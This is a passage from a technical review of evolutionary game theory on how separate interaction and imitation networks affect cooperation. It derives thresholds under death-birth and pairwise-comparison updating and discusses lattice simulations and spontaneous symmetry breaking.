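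Random networks may not meet these requirements, even if every node has the same number of links. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games*, give the example of the Tietze graph, which has 12 nodes with three links each. In a snowdrift game under the death-birth rule, a lone cooperator takes over this network with probability 0.378 from one node and 0.419 from another. They proved that on jointly symmetric networks this probability is the same from every starting node, for any update rule and any strength of selection.

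### Identity by descent

Allen and Nowak begin by adding rare mutations. With a small probability u, an individual who would copy somebody takes one of the two strategies at random instead. Two individuals are identical by descent if no mutation separates either of them from their common ancestor, in which case they have the same strategy. Otherwise their strategies are independent, and each cooperates with probability 1/2. So if an individual has probability q of being identical by descent to a given cooperator, that individual cooperates with probability (1 + q)/2. At the end of the calculation they let u go to zero, so the result applies to a population without mutation.

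Random walks measure distance. An (n, m) walk takes n steps on the imitation network and m steps on the interaction network. Its return probability, p(n,m), is the chance that it ends where it began. The chance that the individuals at its two ends are identical by descent is q(n,m).

Suppose that payoffs have no influence. If the two ends of a walk are different people, one of them changed strategy more recently, and that person copied somebody one imitation step further away. Apart from mutation, the two are therefore as alike as the ends of a walk with one more imitation step. If the walk has returned to its start, both ends are the same person and the resemblance is perfect. Combining these cases gives, for small u,

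q(n,m) − q(n+1,m) = u × [N p(n,m) − 1].

The term N p(n,m) comes from walks that have returned to their start, and the −1 comes from mutation.

### The death-birth threshold in a finite population

As on a single network, the death-birth rule favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average, than its competitors two imitation steps away. The cooperator always pays c, while a competitor pays it only when cooperating too, so the difference in cost depends on q(0,0) − q(2,0). The difference in help received depends on how much more often the cooperator's partners cooperate than the competitor's partners do, which is a matter of q(0,1) − q(2,1). The condition is

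b[q(0,1) − q(2,1)] > c[q(0,0) − q(2,0)].

Each bracket spans two imitation steps, so the formula for a single step applies twice. A walk of no steps is always at its start, so p(0,0) = 1. Without self-loops, which are links from an individual to itself, a walk of one step never is, so p(1,0) and p(0,1) are zero. The cost bracket is then u(N − 1) − u, or u(N − 2). The benefit bracket is −u + u[N p(1,1) − 1], or u[N p(1,1) − 2]. Cancelling u gives

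b[N p(1,1) − 2] > c(N − 2).

In a very large population the two subtractions of 2 are negligible, and the condition becomes b × p(1,1) > c. Since p(1,1) = l/(gh), this is b/c > hg/l, the result from pair approximation. Short loops change how alike individuals are at each distance, but their effect cancels in the differences. The threshold depends only on N and p(1,1), so it is the same on the lake as on any other symmetric pair of networks with these degrees.

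For (6, 6, 2) and N = 100, N p(1,1) is 100/18, or 5.56, so the threshold is 98/3.56, or about 27.6, instead of 18. In terms of c/b, the threshold falls from 0.056 to 0.036, a shift of about 0.019, close to the 0.018 in the simulations on random networks. The exact condition also explains why the simulated shift was nearly the same for all seven combinations of degrees, since the theoretical shift is 2[1 − p(1,1)]/(N − 2), which hardly varies as long as p(1,1) is small.

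The next table compares the exact thresholds for b/c with those implied by the average shifts in the simulations.

| h, g, l | N = 500, exact | N = 500, simulated | N = 100, exact | N = 100, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 26.6 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The agreement is good, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because random networks lack the required symmetry. The condition also sets a minimum population size. With degrees (6, 6, 2), no benefit satisfies the condition unless there are more than 36 individuals.

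Weighted links can measure overlap more realistically than a count of shared links. The value of p(1,1) is the sum, over everyone an individual knows, of that person's share of the individual's copying times their share of the individual's games. If two of a farmer's six partners are also role models, and each accounts for a quarter of the farmer's games and a quarter of the copying, then p(1,1) is 2 × 1/16, or 1/8, and the threshold in a large population is 8 instead of 18. A few strong ties used for both games and copying can therefore compensate for many ties used for only one of them.

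Under the imitation rule, the cooperator's payoff has to exceed a mixture of the payoffs one and two imitation steps away, with weights 2/(g + 2) and g/(g + 2). The exact condition is

b[gN p(1,1) − 2g − 2] > c[N(g + 2) − 2g − 2].

For (6, 6, 2) and N = 100, the threshold is 40.7 instead of 24, a shift in c/b of about 0.017. For all seven combinations, the shift is smaller than under the death-birth rule. This probably explains why the imitation simulations with 100 individuals fitted less well after Ohtsuki and colleagues applied the death-birth shift to them.

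The method also covers other games with two strategies. With R, S, T and P as the payoffs in the earlier table, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when σR + S > T + σP. Under the death-birth rule without self-loops,

σ = [1 + p(1,1) − 4/N] / [1 − p(1,1)].

For large populations, this confirms the snowdrift condition that Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained from pair approximation. Population size matters much less in the snowdrift game. Without overlap, the required b/c is 1.54 for 100 individuals and 1.5 for a very large population.

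### Why birth-death updating never favours cooperation

Under the birth-death rule and pairwise comparison, a cooperator has to earn more than individuals one imitation step away. The condition becomes

b[q(0,1) − q(1,1)] > c[q(0,0) − q(1,0)],

which works out as −b > c(N − 1). No positive b and c can satisfy it. The imitation network has dropped out entirely, so no choice of role models helps, and neither does any choice of partners as long as nobody plays against themselves. For any game with two strategies, σ is (N − 2)/N, exactly the value for a well-mixed population of the same size. The result is also the same if payoffs determine who dies and a random neighbour takes the place.

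When the interaction and imitation networks do not overlap, the condition is still −b > c(N − 1), even though none of a cooperator's partners is a direct competitor. This case is a clean test of the usual explanation, that cooperators compete with the people they help.

Allen and Nowak propose instead that a cooperator's competitors receive more help than the cooperator does. This is true, since q(1,1) is larger than q(0,1), but the difference is tiny. With N = 100, b = 5 and c = 1, the help contributes −5 to the balance and the cost contributes −99. Cooperation fails mainly because cooperators and their neighbours receive almost the same amount of help, so the help does not offset the cost.

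### The kin-selection reading

Kin-selection theory, which biologists use to explain help among relatives, makes it easier to see why the help cancels out. The theory uses an act's inclusive fitness effect, which is the sum of its effects on everyone's reproduction, each weighted by that person's relatedness to the helper. Relatedness here means genetic or cultural resemblance compared with the population average, so it can be negative.

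Suppose Ada helps Ben. Under the birth-death rule, Ben has more offspring, and they displace his neighbours on the imitation network. On average, these neighbours are as closely related to Ada as Ben is, apart from a small effect of mutation, so Ada's relatives lose about as much from the displacement as they gain through Ben. Local competition around Ben therefore cancels the effect of the help. Separating the networks cannot prevent this, because Ben always competes with his neighbours on the imitation network, whether or not Ada is one of them.

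Under the death-birth rule, Ben's extra offspring fill vacancies that would otherwise have gone to people two imitation steps from him. If Ben is one of Ada's role models and the population is large enough, these people are on average less closely related to Ada than he is, so selection can favor helping him. If he is only her interaction partner, they are slightly more closely related to her than he is, so selection cannot favor helping him.

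Taylor, Day and Wild (2007) brought this approach to evolutionary games on networks in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*. They used inclusive fitness to derive a simple condition for cooperation on a large class of finite networks. The condition includes the correction for population size that Allen and Nowak later proved through identity by descent. Taylor, Day and Wild required a somewhat stronger symmetry: for any two individuals, some relabelling of the network swaps them. A later kin-selection model, *Inclusive and personal fitness in synergistic evolutionary games on graphs* (2013), gives each link one probability for playing the game and a separate one for displacing the neighbour.

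The kin-selection interpretation works for the donation game because each person's cooperation contributes separately to everybody else's payoff. In the snowdrift game, a payoff depends on the combination of two strategies and can't be divided into separate contributions, so, as Allen and colleagues point out, a single individual has no well-defined inclusive fitness effect.

### Arbitrary pairs of networks

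The exact method of Allen and colleagues for irregular networks, which traces ancestry backwards until two lineages meet, also allows two different networks. The meeting times depend only on the imitation network, because strategies spread along it. The interaction network determines which pairs of individuals to average over. If t(n,m) is the average meeting time for the two ends of an (n, m) walk, the death-birth threshold is

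t(2,0) / [t(2,1) − t(0,1)].

The denominator is positive if cooperators share a recent ancestor with their own partners more often than with their competitors' partners. If it is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. These averages weight each walk's starting point by its total link weight on the imitation network.

In the example of the lake with six farms, each farmer swaps labour with both neighbours and learns from two people at a market and one on a shared lane. The two networks have joint symmetry, but their matrices do not commute, because an imitation step followed by an interaction step can take Ada to Cleo, through Ben, and the opposite order cannot. On average, Ada's lineage meets that of Ben, who shares her lane, after 5.4 steps; those of Cleo and Eva, who share her market, after 4.8; and those of Dan and Finn after 6.6.

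Ada's partners are Ben and Finn, so t(0,1) is 6. The other two averages are t(2,0) = 4 and t(2,1) = 5, so the denominator is −1. Selection therefore cannot favour cooperation on this lake, however large the benefit. In terms of kin selection, Ada's relatedness is −0.15 to Ben and −0.40 to Finn. Selection would favour farmers who harm their partners at a cost to themselves, if the harm is more than four times the cost.

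Allen and Nowak's condition gives the same numbers, since N − 2 is 4 and N p(1,1) − 2 is −1. The results agree because, on a symmetric imitation network, an imitation step changes the average meeting time by the same amount whichever end of the pair takes it. The derivation relies only on this property, so the commuting requirement is stricter than necessary. With 60 farms in the same pattern, where everyone learns from the farmers two places away on each side and from one neighbour on a shared lane, the threshold is 7.25. It approaches 6 as the number of farms around the lake increases.

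On irregular networks, the formula leads to a different conclusion about overlap. Recall the imitation network of many large stars with their hubs all linked together, which needs a ratio of only 3/2 if people also play along its links. Now let the outer members of each star play only with other outer members of the same star, and let each hub play with one outer member of another star. No link belongs to both networks. For m stars, with m above 2 and very many members in each, the threshold works out as

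(3m − 1)/(m − 2),

which approaches 3 when there are many stars.

Cooperation can succeed here because the outer members of a star all copy the same hub. This makes them alike even though they don't copy one another, so cooperators among them help other cooperators. When the hub changes strategy, it copies either one of its own outer members or another hub. In a cooperative star, the outer members benefit from each other's help, which makes the hub more likely to copy them and less likely to copy a defecting hub. Separating the networks still doubles the required ratio, but having no overlap between them rules out cooperation only on sufficiently regular networks.

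### Self-loops in one network or both

A self-loop on the imitation network means that an individual may keep its own strategy when it updates. On the interaction network, it means that the individual also plays against itself, so a cooperator receives part of its own benefit.

Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, treat self-loops as a tendency to keep one's own strategy and find that they help cooperation. They studied the death-birth rule on networks where everyone has k neighbours and the same self-loop. If k is above 2 and the population is larger than 2k, a loop of any strength lowers the threshold for cooperation. This appears to contradict the result for the imitation rule, under which the chance to keep one's strategy raises the threshold from k to k + 2.

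The payoffs resolve the contradiction. In the model of Zeng and colleagues, individuals also play against themselves, so the loops belong to both networks. Their formula for regular networks is the same as the condition that Allen and Nowak had already proved for a single symmetric network with self-loops. For two networks, that condition is

b[N p(0,1) + N p(1,1) − 2] > c[N + N p(1,0) − 2].

A loop on the imitation network increases p(1,0), which adds to the cost side, while a loop on the interaction network increases p(0,1), which adds to the benefit side.

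*The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki, 2023) separated the two effects by giving the loops different weights. In a large population, with only an imitation loop of weight w, the threshold rises from k to k(1 + w)/(1 − w). With only an interaction loop of weight w, it falls to k/[1 + (k − 1)w]. The following table shows the case of four neighbours, where each loop has the same weight as the link to each neighbour.

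| Self-loops of weight 1/5 | b/c needed for k = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Imitation network only | 6 |
| Interaction network only | 2.5 |
| Both networks | 3 |

The 6 in the second row equals k + 2. An individual that gives its own strategy the same weight as each neighbour's is following the imitation rule, so the two results agree. Sticking to one's strategy makes cooperation harder, and the improvement Zeng and colleagues found comes from playing against oneself.

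The balance depends on the strength of the loops and the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, an imitation loop of weight 3/5 exactly cancels the advantage of an interaction loop of weight 1/5. On a long ring, weak loops in both networks make cooperation slightly harder. Loops half as strong as the link to each neighbour raise the threshold from 2 to 2.14.

Wang and colleagues justify interaction loops by noting that offspring often live close to their parents, so individuals interact with copies of themselves. But a loop also changes what cooperation means, because it returns part of the benefit to the cooperator. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, selection can favour cooperation on symmetric networks only through this returned benefit. In a large population the condition is b × p(0,1) > c, where b × p(0,1) is the benefit a cooperator receives from itself and c is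 the cost of cooperating.

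## Square lattices where players imitate beyond their partners

The rule b/c > hg/l implies that extra role models who are not partners make cooperation harder. On a large square lattice where everyone plays with four neighbours and copies the same four, the death-birth threshold is 4. If everyone also copies the eight players two steps away, the threshold triples to 12. But when Wu and Wang (2007) simulated this arrangement under a different copying rule in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, cooperators did much better with twelve role models than with four.

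### Four partners and up to 40 role models

Wu and Wang use a lattice of 200 × 200 players whose opposite edges join, so there is no boundary. Each player plays the donation game with its four nearest neighbours and adds up the payoffs. They divide all payoffs by b − c, which leaves a single parameter, r = c/(b − c).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −r |
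| Defect | 1 + r | 0 |

The ratio b/c equals 1 + 1/r, so r = 0.02 means that the benefit is 51 times the cost.

Players update their strategies by pairwise comparison with one random role model, at a noise level of K = 0.1. Payoffs range from about 0 to 4, so selection is strong. If the role model earns one unit more than the player, the player copies it with a probability above 99.99 per cent.

Each player can copy any player within d steps on the lattice, which gives 4, 12, 24 or 40 role models for d = 1 to 4. In another case, everyone can copy anyone. Each run started from a random mixture of cooperators and defectors and lasted 16,000 rounds. Wu and Wang averaged the share of cooperators over the last 4,000 rounds and over ten runs. They tried asynchronous updating, where players change one at a time, and synchronous updating, where all change at once.

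Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, examine the ordinary case of d = 1 with the same rule and noise. Cooperators die out once c/b exceeds 0.0211, so they need a benefit of at least 47 times the cost to survive. Even at lower costs, they only coexist with defectors.

With d = 2, 3 or 4, cooperators eliminate defectors at low r, the two strategies coexist at intermediate r, and only defectors survive at high r. Cooperation does best at d = 2, where synchronous and asynchronous updating give nearly the same share of cooperators. Under asynchronous updating, d = 3 and d = 4 (24 and 40 role models) support more cooperation than d = 1 (four role models) only within a very small range of r, which shrinks as d grows. If everyone can copy anyone, cooperators die out at any positive cost. Under synchronous updating, every enlarged neighbourhood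 supports more cooperation than d = 1, and cooperators survive at very low r even when everyone can copy anyone.

The gain therefore peaks at an intermediate neighbourhood size. Wu and Wang also adapted pair approximation to separate interaction and imitation neighbourhoods. Their approximation reproduces the peak at d = 2 and the extinction of cooperators when everyone can copy anyone, but it underestimates the benefit of wider copying at low r and overestimates it at high r.

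### What happens at the edge of a cluster

Wu and Wang left the explanation for future work, noting only the familiar point that compact clusters protect cooperators. But their payoffs and copying rule suggest how wider copying could help a cluster and why very wide copying could harm it.

At r = 0.02, a defector earns 0.08 more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating partners, while one more cooperating partner is worth about 1. Copying therefore almost always favours the player with more cooperating partners. The defector's advantage matters only when the two have equal numbers, in which case a cooperator switches to defection with a probability of 69 per cent and a defector switches to cooperation with a probability of 31 per cent.

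Suppose cooperators fill the lower half of a region and defectors fill the upper half, with a straight border between them. One defector just above the border becomes a cooperator. It has one cooperating partner, directly below, and earns 0.94. The defectors to its left and right now have two cooperating partners each, the new cooperator and the one directly below, and each earns 2.04.

If the newcomer copies only its partners, half of its comparisons are with these two defectors, and it has a 67 per cent chance of returning to defection at its next update. With twelve role models, only a sixth of its comparisons are with the two defectors. The other role models include cooperators deeper in the cluster and defectors who earn nothing. The chance of returning to defection falls to 34 per cent.

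Wider copying also makes a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators easier to remove. The defector earns 4.08, while its four partners, whom it exploits, earn 2.98 each. If it can copy only these partners, it becomes a cooperator about once in 60,000 updates. Hauert and Szabó found that such isolated defectors persist on the ordinary lattice even when cooperating would be slightly profitable in itself. With d = 2, the defector can also copy eight cooperators whom it does not exploit and who earn 4 each, so it switches with probability 21 per cent per update. This probably explains why cooperators can take over the whole lattice only when d is above 1. However, those eight cooperators can now copy the defector as well.

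Both examples have the same explanation. Cooperators make their partners look successful and defectors make theirs look unsuccessful, so a comparison between partners is biased towards defection. Imitating players further away reduces this bias.

The disadvantage is that cooperation also spreads to players who have no cooperating partners. A defector two rows from the border may copy a cooperator even though all four of its own partners defect. It then earns −0.08, less than any defector. The next table gives the size of both effects at r = 0.02. The last column shows the share of new cooperators who start without a cooperating partner, assuming a straight border.

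| d | Role models | Newcomer at the border returns to defection | New cooperators without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 12 | 34% | 20% |
| 3 | 24 | 23% | 36% |
| 4 | 40 | 17% | 47% |

Most of the improvement in the third column comes from increasing the number of role models from four to twelve, while the share of unsupported cooperators keeps rising. This is consistent with a peak at d = 2 but does not prove it, because the calculation covers only the first moves at an idealised border.

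### Unequal numbers of role models

In a second model, Wu and Wang keep four partners for every player but let the number of role models, k, vary between players. The distribution of k is proportional to k^(−γ), with a minimum k of four. Players take their role models from the nearest available places. A lower γ means more role models on average and larger differences in k between players.

Cooperation again peaks at an intermediate γ of about 1.7. When γ is 2, cooperators have more role models on average than defectors, both at r = 0.012, where cooperators dominate, and at r = 0.028, where defectors dominate. Wu and Wang conclude that players with more role models are more likely to cooperate. However, they ran this model only with synchronous updating, under which even copying from the whole population helps cooperators. It is unclear whether unequal numbers of role models would still help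 cooperation if players updated one at a time.

### When investment varies by degree

*Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, published three years earlier by Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their game, a player chooses how much to invest rather than whether to cooperate. An investment of I costs the player 0.7I and gives the partner 8(1 − e^(−I)). The partners' combined payoff is highest when each invests about 2.4, but each player maximizes their own payoff by investing nothing.

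Players occupy a 70 × 70 lattice with square neighbourhoods. A radius of 1 covers the eight surrounding players, a radius of 2 covers 24, and so on. Separate radii determine whom a player plays with and whom it learns from. When a player updates, it adopts the investment of the highest earner in its learning neighbourhood, with occasional small mutations.

When the two radii are equal, cooperation persists even in fairly large neighbourhoods. Average investment is about 1.05 at radius 1 and nearly the same at radius 2. It falls to 0.85 at radius 3, to 0.6 at radius 4 and to 0.04 at radius 5, where each player has 120 neighbours.

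Unequal radii are far more damaging. Investment collapses if they differ by one or more, whichever is larger. To find the limit, Ifti and colleagues introduced fractional radii, where a player includes members of the next ring only with some probability. With a playing radius of 2, investment persists at learning radii of 1.8 and 2.2, but is very small at 1.5 and zero at 1.4. The results are the same in the other direction, so cooperation breaks down at a difference of about 0.5. For players with 24 partners, this limit corresponds to roughly 15 or 35 role models.

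Ifti and colleagues suggest that a wide learning neighbourhood tempts cooperators to copy successful defectors who are not their partners, and that cooperators with a wide playing neighbourhood meet too many exploiters. They also let the radii of the two neighbourhoods evolve. Each player started with two random radii between 1 and 4, and players copied both radii along with the investment of a more successful neighbour. The two radii moved towards each other, and investment stayed almost as high as in the original model, where both radii were 1.

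Wu and Wang attribute the disagreement to their use of two pure strategies instead of a continuous range. This is possible, but the models also differ in other ways, including neighbourhood shape, mutation and the copying rule. The copying rule could matter a great deal. If players copy the best performer they can see, a single very successful exploiter can convert everyone within range, and players with a larger range are more likely to see one. But if players consider one role model chosen at random, a larger range makes each exploiter less likely to be chosen. Neither study varies the copying rule while holding the rest constant.

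Later simulations with random role models lend some support to this explanation. Xia, Miao and Zhang (2013), in *Impact of neighborhood separation on the spatial reciprocity*, enlarged each neighbourhood on a square lattice while holding the other fixed. In both cases, a medium size was best for cooperation. Huang and Luo (2015), in *Impact of separation of interaction and replacement neighborhoods on spatial reciprocity*, combined two types of player. One type plays with eight neighbours and copies from four, and the other does the reverse. Cooperation was highest with a moderate share of each type, which Huang and Luo link to the formation of a giant cluster. Both types use different neighbourhoods for playing and copying, so the result does not show that separation is better than using the same neighbours for both.

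### Which assumptions could reverse the result

Under weak selection and the death-birth rule, no such peak appears on a symmetric lattice. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, calculated thresholds for a lattice with eight partners per player. The required b/c was 20.44 whether players learned from all eight partners or from only six or four of them. The exact condition for symmetric networks gives the same number for a population of 25, because l/(gh) is 1/8 in all three cases. Adding role models who are not partners would lower this fraction and raise the threshold. The threshold fell when Zhao and colleagues distributed the same number of learning links unevenly, so unequal access to role models can help cooperation even under weak selection.

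Wu and Wang attribute the difference between their result and that of Ohtsuki and colleagues to the details of the copying rule and the strength of selection. They regard their rule as a form of imitation, but it is pairwise comparison, and the distinction between the two rules is decisive under weak selection. The lattice meets Allen and Nowak's symmetry conditions for every value of d, so their theorem for pairwise comparison rules out cooperation there under weak selection. Cooperators survive on Wu and Wang's lattice even when d = 1, so this result lies outside the weak-selection theory and does not contradict it.

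The starting population also differs. In the weak-selection theory of the donation game, the direction of selection does not depend on how many players already cooperate, so a mixed start alone should not reverse it. Under strong selection, the starting population can decide the outcome. At r = 0.02 and d = 1, a lone cooperator earns −0.08 while its partners earn 1.02, and it has about one chance in 60,000 of gaining a second cooperator before it switches to defection. This is already below 1/N, which is one in 40,000 on this lattice, so selection opposes cooperation by the single-mutant criterion. Yet Hauert and Szabó's benchmark implies that cooperators persist at the same cost if enough of them are present at the start, because some of them begin in clusters.

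Long-run frequency thus shows whether established clusters can hold out against defectors, while fixation probability shows whether one cooperator can start a cluster and take over. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, Inaba and Akiyama (2023) similarly defend mixed starts on the grounds that a lone cooperator is likely to disappear before any cluster can form.

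The simulations test these differences only partly. Wu and Wang compared neighbourhood sizes and the two kinds of updating, but they kept K at 0.1 and always began with a mixture. The theorem for weak selection strongly supports their appeal to strong selection, but they did not measure how the advantage of twelve role models changes as selection weakens. Noise alone has a large effect on the ordinary lattice. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators tolerate the highest cost when K is about 0.3, and that the tolerable cost falls to zero as K becomes very small or very large.

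Inaba and Akiyama varied more of the assumptions, using three update rules and several strengths of selection. Players started with equal chances of cooperating or defecting, and the networks included regular ones with four links per player. The study extended the range of play and the range of copying separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, extending copying alone generally did not help cooperation, so a mixed start and strong selection are not enough to guarantee a gain from wider copying. However, the study tested benefit-to-cost ratios of only 1.1 to 1.9, whereas the gains on Wu and Wang's lattice appeared at ratios of several dozen.

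## A lattice where nobody copies a partner

Wu and Wang let players copy other people as well as their partners, whereas Hauert and Szabó don't let players copy their partners at all. In Hauert and Szabó's model, each player on a square lattice plays the donation game with its four nearest neighbours and copies only its four diagonal neighbours, so h = 4, g = 4 and l = 0. On large random networks without overlap, cooperators die out under weak selection however large the benefit. On this lattice they can survive for a very long time, though often in only one half of the population.

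### Black squares and white squares

The lattice can be coloured like a chessboard. Each player plays only with its four nearest neighbours, which are on the other colour, and copies only its four diagonal neighbours, which are on its own. Opposite edges of the board join, and each side has an even number of squares, so the colours also alternate where the edges meet. Two diagonal neighbours never play each other, but they share two partners.

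Since strategies cannot spread from one colour to the other, each colour can become uniform on its own. The population therefore has four possible end states instead of two: CC, where everyone cooperates; DD, where everyone defects; CD, where black players cooperate and white players defect; and DC, the reverse. In CD, every black player pays four costs and receives nothing, while every white player receives four benefits and pays nothing.

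Hauert and Szabó measure payoffs in units of b, which leaves the cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/b as the only parameter of the game. Each player compares payoffs with one random diagonal neighbour and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[(Π_own − Π_other)/K]). At K = 0.5, the value used in most of the simulations without overlap, having one more cooperating partner raises a neighbour's chance of being copied from 50 to 88 per cent. Saving the cost of cooperation, 4r, raises it only to 52 per cent at r = 0.01.

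### Cheaper cooperation, less equal cooperation

Hauert and Szabó ran the model at K = 0.5 on lattices more than 1,000 players wide, for at least 100,000 generations. As the cost falls, the population passes through four regimes.

| r = c/b | b/c | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.0406 | Below 25 | Cooperators die out in both colours |
| 0.0074 to 0.0406 | 25 to 135 | Both colours have the same share of cooperators |
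| 0.0018 to 0.0074 | 135 to 556 | One colour cooperates more than the other |
| Below 0.0018 | Above 556 | Usually one colour all cooperators, the other all defectors |

The rules are the same for black and white, but one colour ends up cooperating more, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. Chance and the starting configuration decide which colour it is. That colour earns less on average because it gives more help than it gets.

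In the two middle regimes, cooperators and defectors coexist only temporarily, because any finite population eventually reaches one of the four end states. A small population may do so quickly by chance, which is why the lattices are large.

Pair approximation misses some of this behaviour even qualitatively, so Hauert and Szabó used an approximation that tracks 2 × 2 blocks of players. It reproduces the split between the colours, but predicts that the split starts at r = 0.022 and that cooperators die out at r = 0.089, two to three times the simulated values. Correlations over longer distances evidently matter a great deal.

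### What happens where regions meet

The split is easier to understand by looking at the borders between regions in different states. Suppose both colours cooperate below a straight horizontal border and both defect above it. A cooperator just below the border has three cooperating partners and earns 3 − 4r. The defectors diagonally above it each have one cooperating partner and earn 1. The cooperator is ahead by almost 2, so regions of mutual cooperation expand quickly into regions of mutual defection.

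Suppose the black players cooperate on both sides of the border and the white players cooperate only below it. Every white player then has four cooperating partners, so white defectors earn 4 and white cooperators earn 4 − 4r. Defection spreads among the white players, but only slightly faster than it would by chance. The same small payoff difference, 4r, determines which way the border between CD and DD moves. Every white player there defects, so black cooperators earn −4r and black defectors earn 0.

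Where the two one-sided regions, CD and DC, meet, the defectors of each colour next to the border have three cooperating partners and the cooperators have one. Both colours therefore turn to defection there, and a strip of DD opens between the regions.

| Regions that meet | Region that expands | Lead in payoff | Chance of copying the leader at r = 0.005, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC and DD | CC | 2 − 4r | 98% |
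| CC and CD | CD | 4r | 51% |
| CD and DD | DD | 4r | 51% |
| CD and DC | DD, between them | 2 + 4r | 98% |

These are first moves at idealised borders, but they agree with the cycle that Hauert and Szabó describe in their simulations. One-sided regions invade mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation invades mutual defection, and mutual defection invades one-sided regions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

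The cycle can amplify a small difference between the colours. If black players happen to cooperate more in some area, most of it is in the state CD. When a patch of CC grows there, its black players see only cooperators among neighbours of their own colour, while its white players also see defectors, who earn slightly more. The patch therefore turns into CD rather than DC, and the area keeps its bias. At higher costs the lead of 4r is larger and defection breaks up one-sided regions faster, which probably explains why the split appears only at low costs. In the simulations, the split begins roughly when the average share of cooperators across the two colours passes one half.

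Hauert and Szabó compare the split to the Ising model of an antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring atoms tend to point in opposite directions. It also has two mirror-image ordered patterns, one of which prevails below a critical temperature. Just below r = 0.0074, the difference between the two shares of cooperators grows as the 1/8 power of the distance from the threshold, as the Ising model predicts. From an evenly balanced start, patches of both patterns form and their average width grows only with the square root of time, so one pattern may take very long to prevail. Starting with unequal shares avoids this delay.

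### Bursts of defection

In a region where black players cooperate and white players defect, small islands of DD keep forming, mainly along borders with DC regions. Most shrink and vanish, but an island that exceeds a critical size keeps growing, and black cooperation collapses across a wide area. The island stops growing when it meets a small cluster of CC, which spreads rapidly through the defectors and raises cooperation in both colours. One-sided regions then slowly invade the new cooperators, until the area looks much as it did before.

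On a lattice 2,000 players wide, these bursts appear as sudden crashes in the more cooperative colour, each followed later by a rise in the other. As r falls, the bursts become larger and rarer. The gap between the colours is widest at about r = 0.003, and at lower values of r the bursts narrow it. Below r = 0.0018 they eventually drive the population into an end state.

That state is usually CD or DC, and Hauert and Szabó explain why. Once all the black players use the same strategy, every white player receives the same help, and white cooperators get exactly 4r less than white defectors. Because r is so small, copying is almost random, so the more common white strategy will probably take over. That strategy is likely to be the opposite of the black one, because the two colours tended to have opposite strategies beforehand. Full cooperation in both colours is the least likely outcome.

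The coin-toss argument works only on small lattices, because a slight bias adds up over many comparisons. If M players share a colour and n of them cooperate when the other colour becomes uniform, their chance of taking over that colour is

(e^(4rn/K) − 1) / (e^(4rM/K) − 1).

At r = 0.0018 and K = 0.5, cooperators who make up half of their colour have a 41 per cent chance of taking it over on a 10 × 10 board, and practically none on a 100 × 100 board. On a large lattice, then, a colour can end up fully cooperative only if its defectors have already disappeared, or nearly so, when the other colour becomes uniform. Large swings can bring this about. In the 2 × 2 approximation at very low cost, they at times push the shares of cooperators in one colour and defectors in the other below one in a million. Two simulation runs on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice are consistent with this explanation. In one,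 cooperators died out early in one colour and then declined in the other, ending in DD. The other run reached CD after huge swings in both colours.

### Two species that help each other

Hauert and Szabó had found the same sequence a year earlier in a model of mutualism, the exchange of goods or services between species. Examples include corals and their algae, and plants and the insects that pollinate them. Partners belong to different species but compete to reproduce mostly within their own, so the two networks are naturally separate.

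In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species* (2024), each species occupies its own square lattice, one above the other. An individual plays with five members of the other species: the one directly opposite and that one's four neighbours. It competes with the four nearest members of its own species. If everyone instead met random members of the other species, the share x of cooperators in either species would change at the rate −cx(1 − x). Cooperators and defectors of the same species would receive equal help, so the benefit would not affect this rate, and cooperation would disappear.

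Cooperation survives on the two lattices when its cost is low, and the regimes appear in the same order as on the chessboard. The noise differs between the two studies, so the thresholds in the next table show the shared pattern but can't be used to judge which arrangement is better for cooperation.

| | Chessboard, K = 0.5 | Two species, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators survive below | r = 0.0406 | r = 0.0228 |
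| The two halves differ below | r = 0.0074 | r = 0.0022 |
| One-sided end states below | r = 0.0018 | r = 0.0004 |

In the two-species model, the link between the species changes with the cost of cooperation. When the cost is high enough to bring cooperators close to extinction, their clusters in one species lie almost exactly opposite clusters in the other, and Hauert and Szabó consider this coordination essential to their survival. As the cost falls, cooperators can survive without such close matching, and at r = 0.005 all four pairings of strategies are about equally common. At still lower costs, cooperators in one species mostly face defectors in the other, so one species mainly produces and the other mainly consumes. The average share of cooperators across both species stays near 50 per cent at these costs. The exploitation is temporary in any given place, and every individual both gives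 and receives in the long run.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Interdependent Networked Game* (2012) had earlier described a comparable split on two coupled networks, which occurred when one of two mirror-image types of cluster died out. The chessboard model shows that a single population on a single lattice splits in the same way if its members copy only along the diagonals.

### How much cost cooperators tolerate

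With full overlap, where players copy the same four neighbours they play with, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators and defectors coexist at K = 0.1 for r between −0.069 and 0.021. The upper limit without overlap is about twice as high, at 0.0406, but it is for K = 0.5. That is close to the noise level of about 0.3 where cooperators with full overlap tolerate the highest cost. The limit with overlap is therefore probably higher at K = 0.5 than at K = 0.1, and at least part of the apparent advantage of separation comes from the difference in noise.

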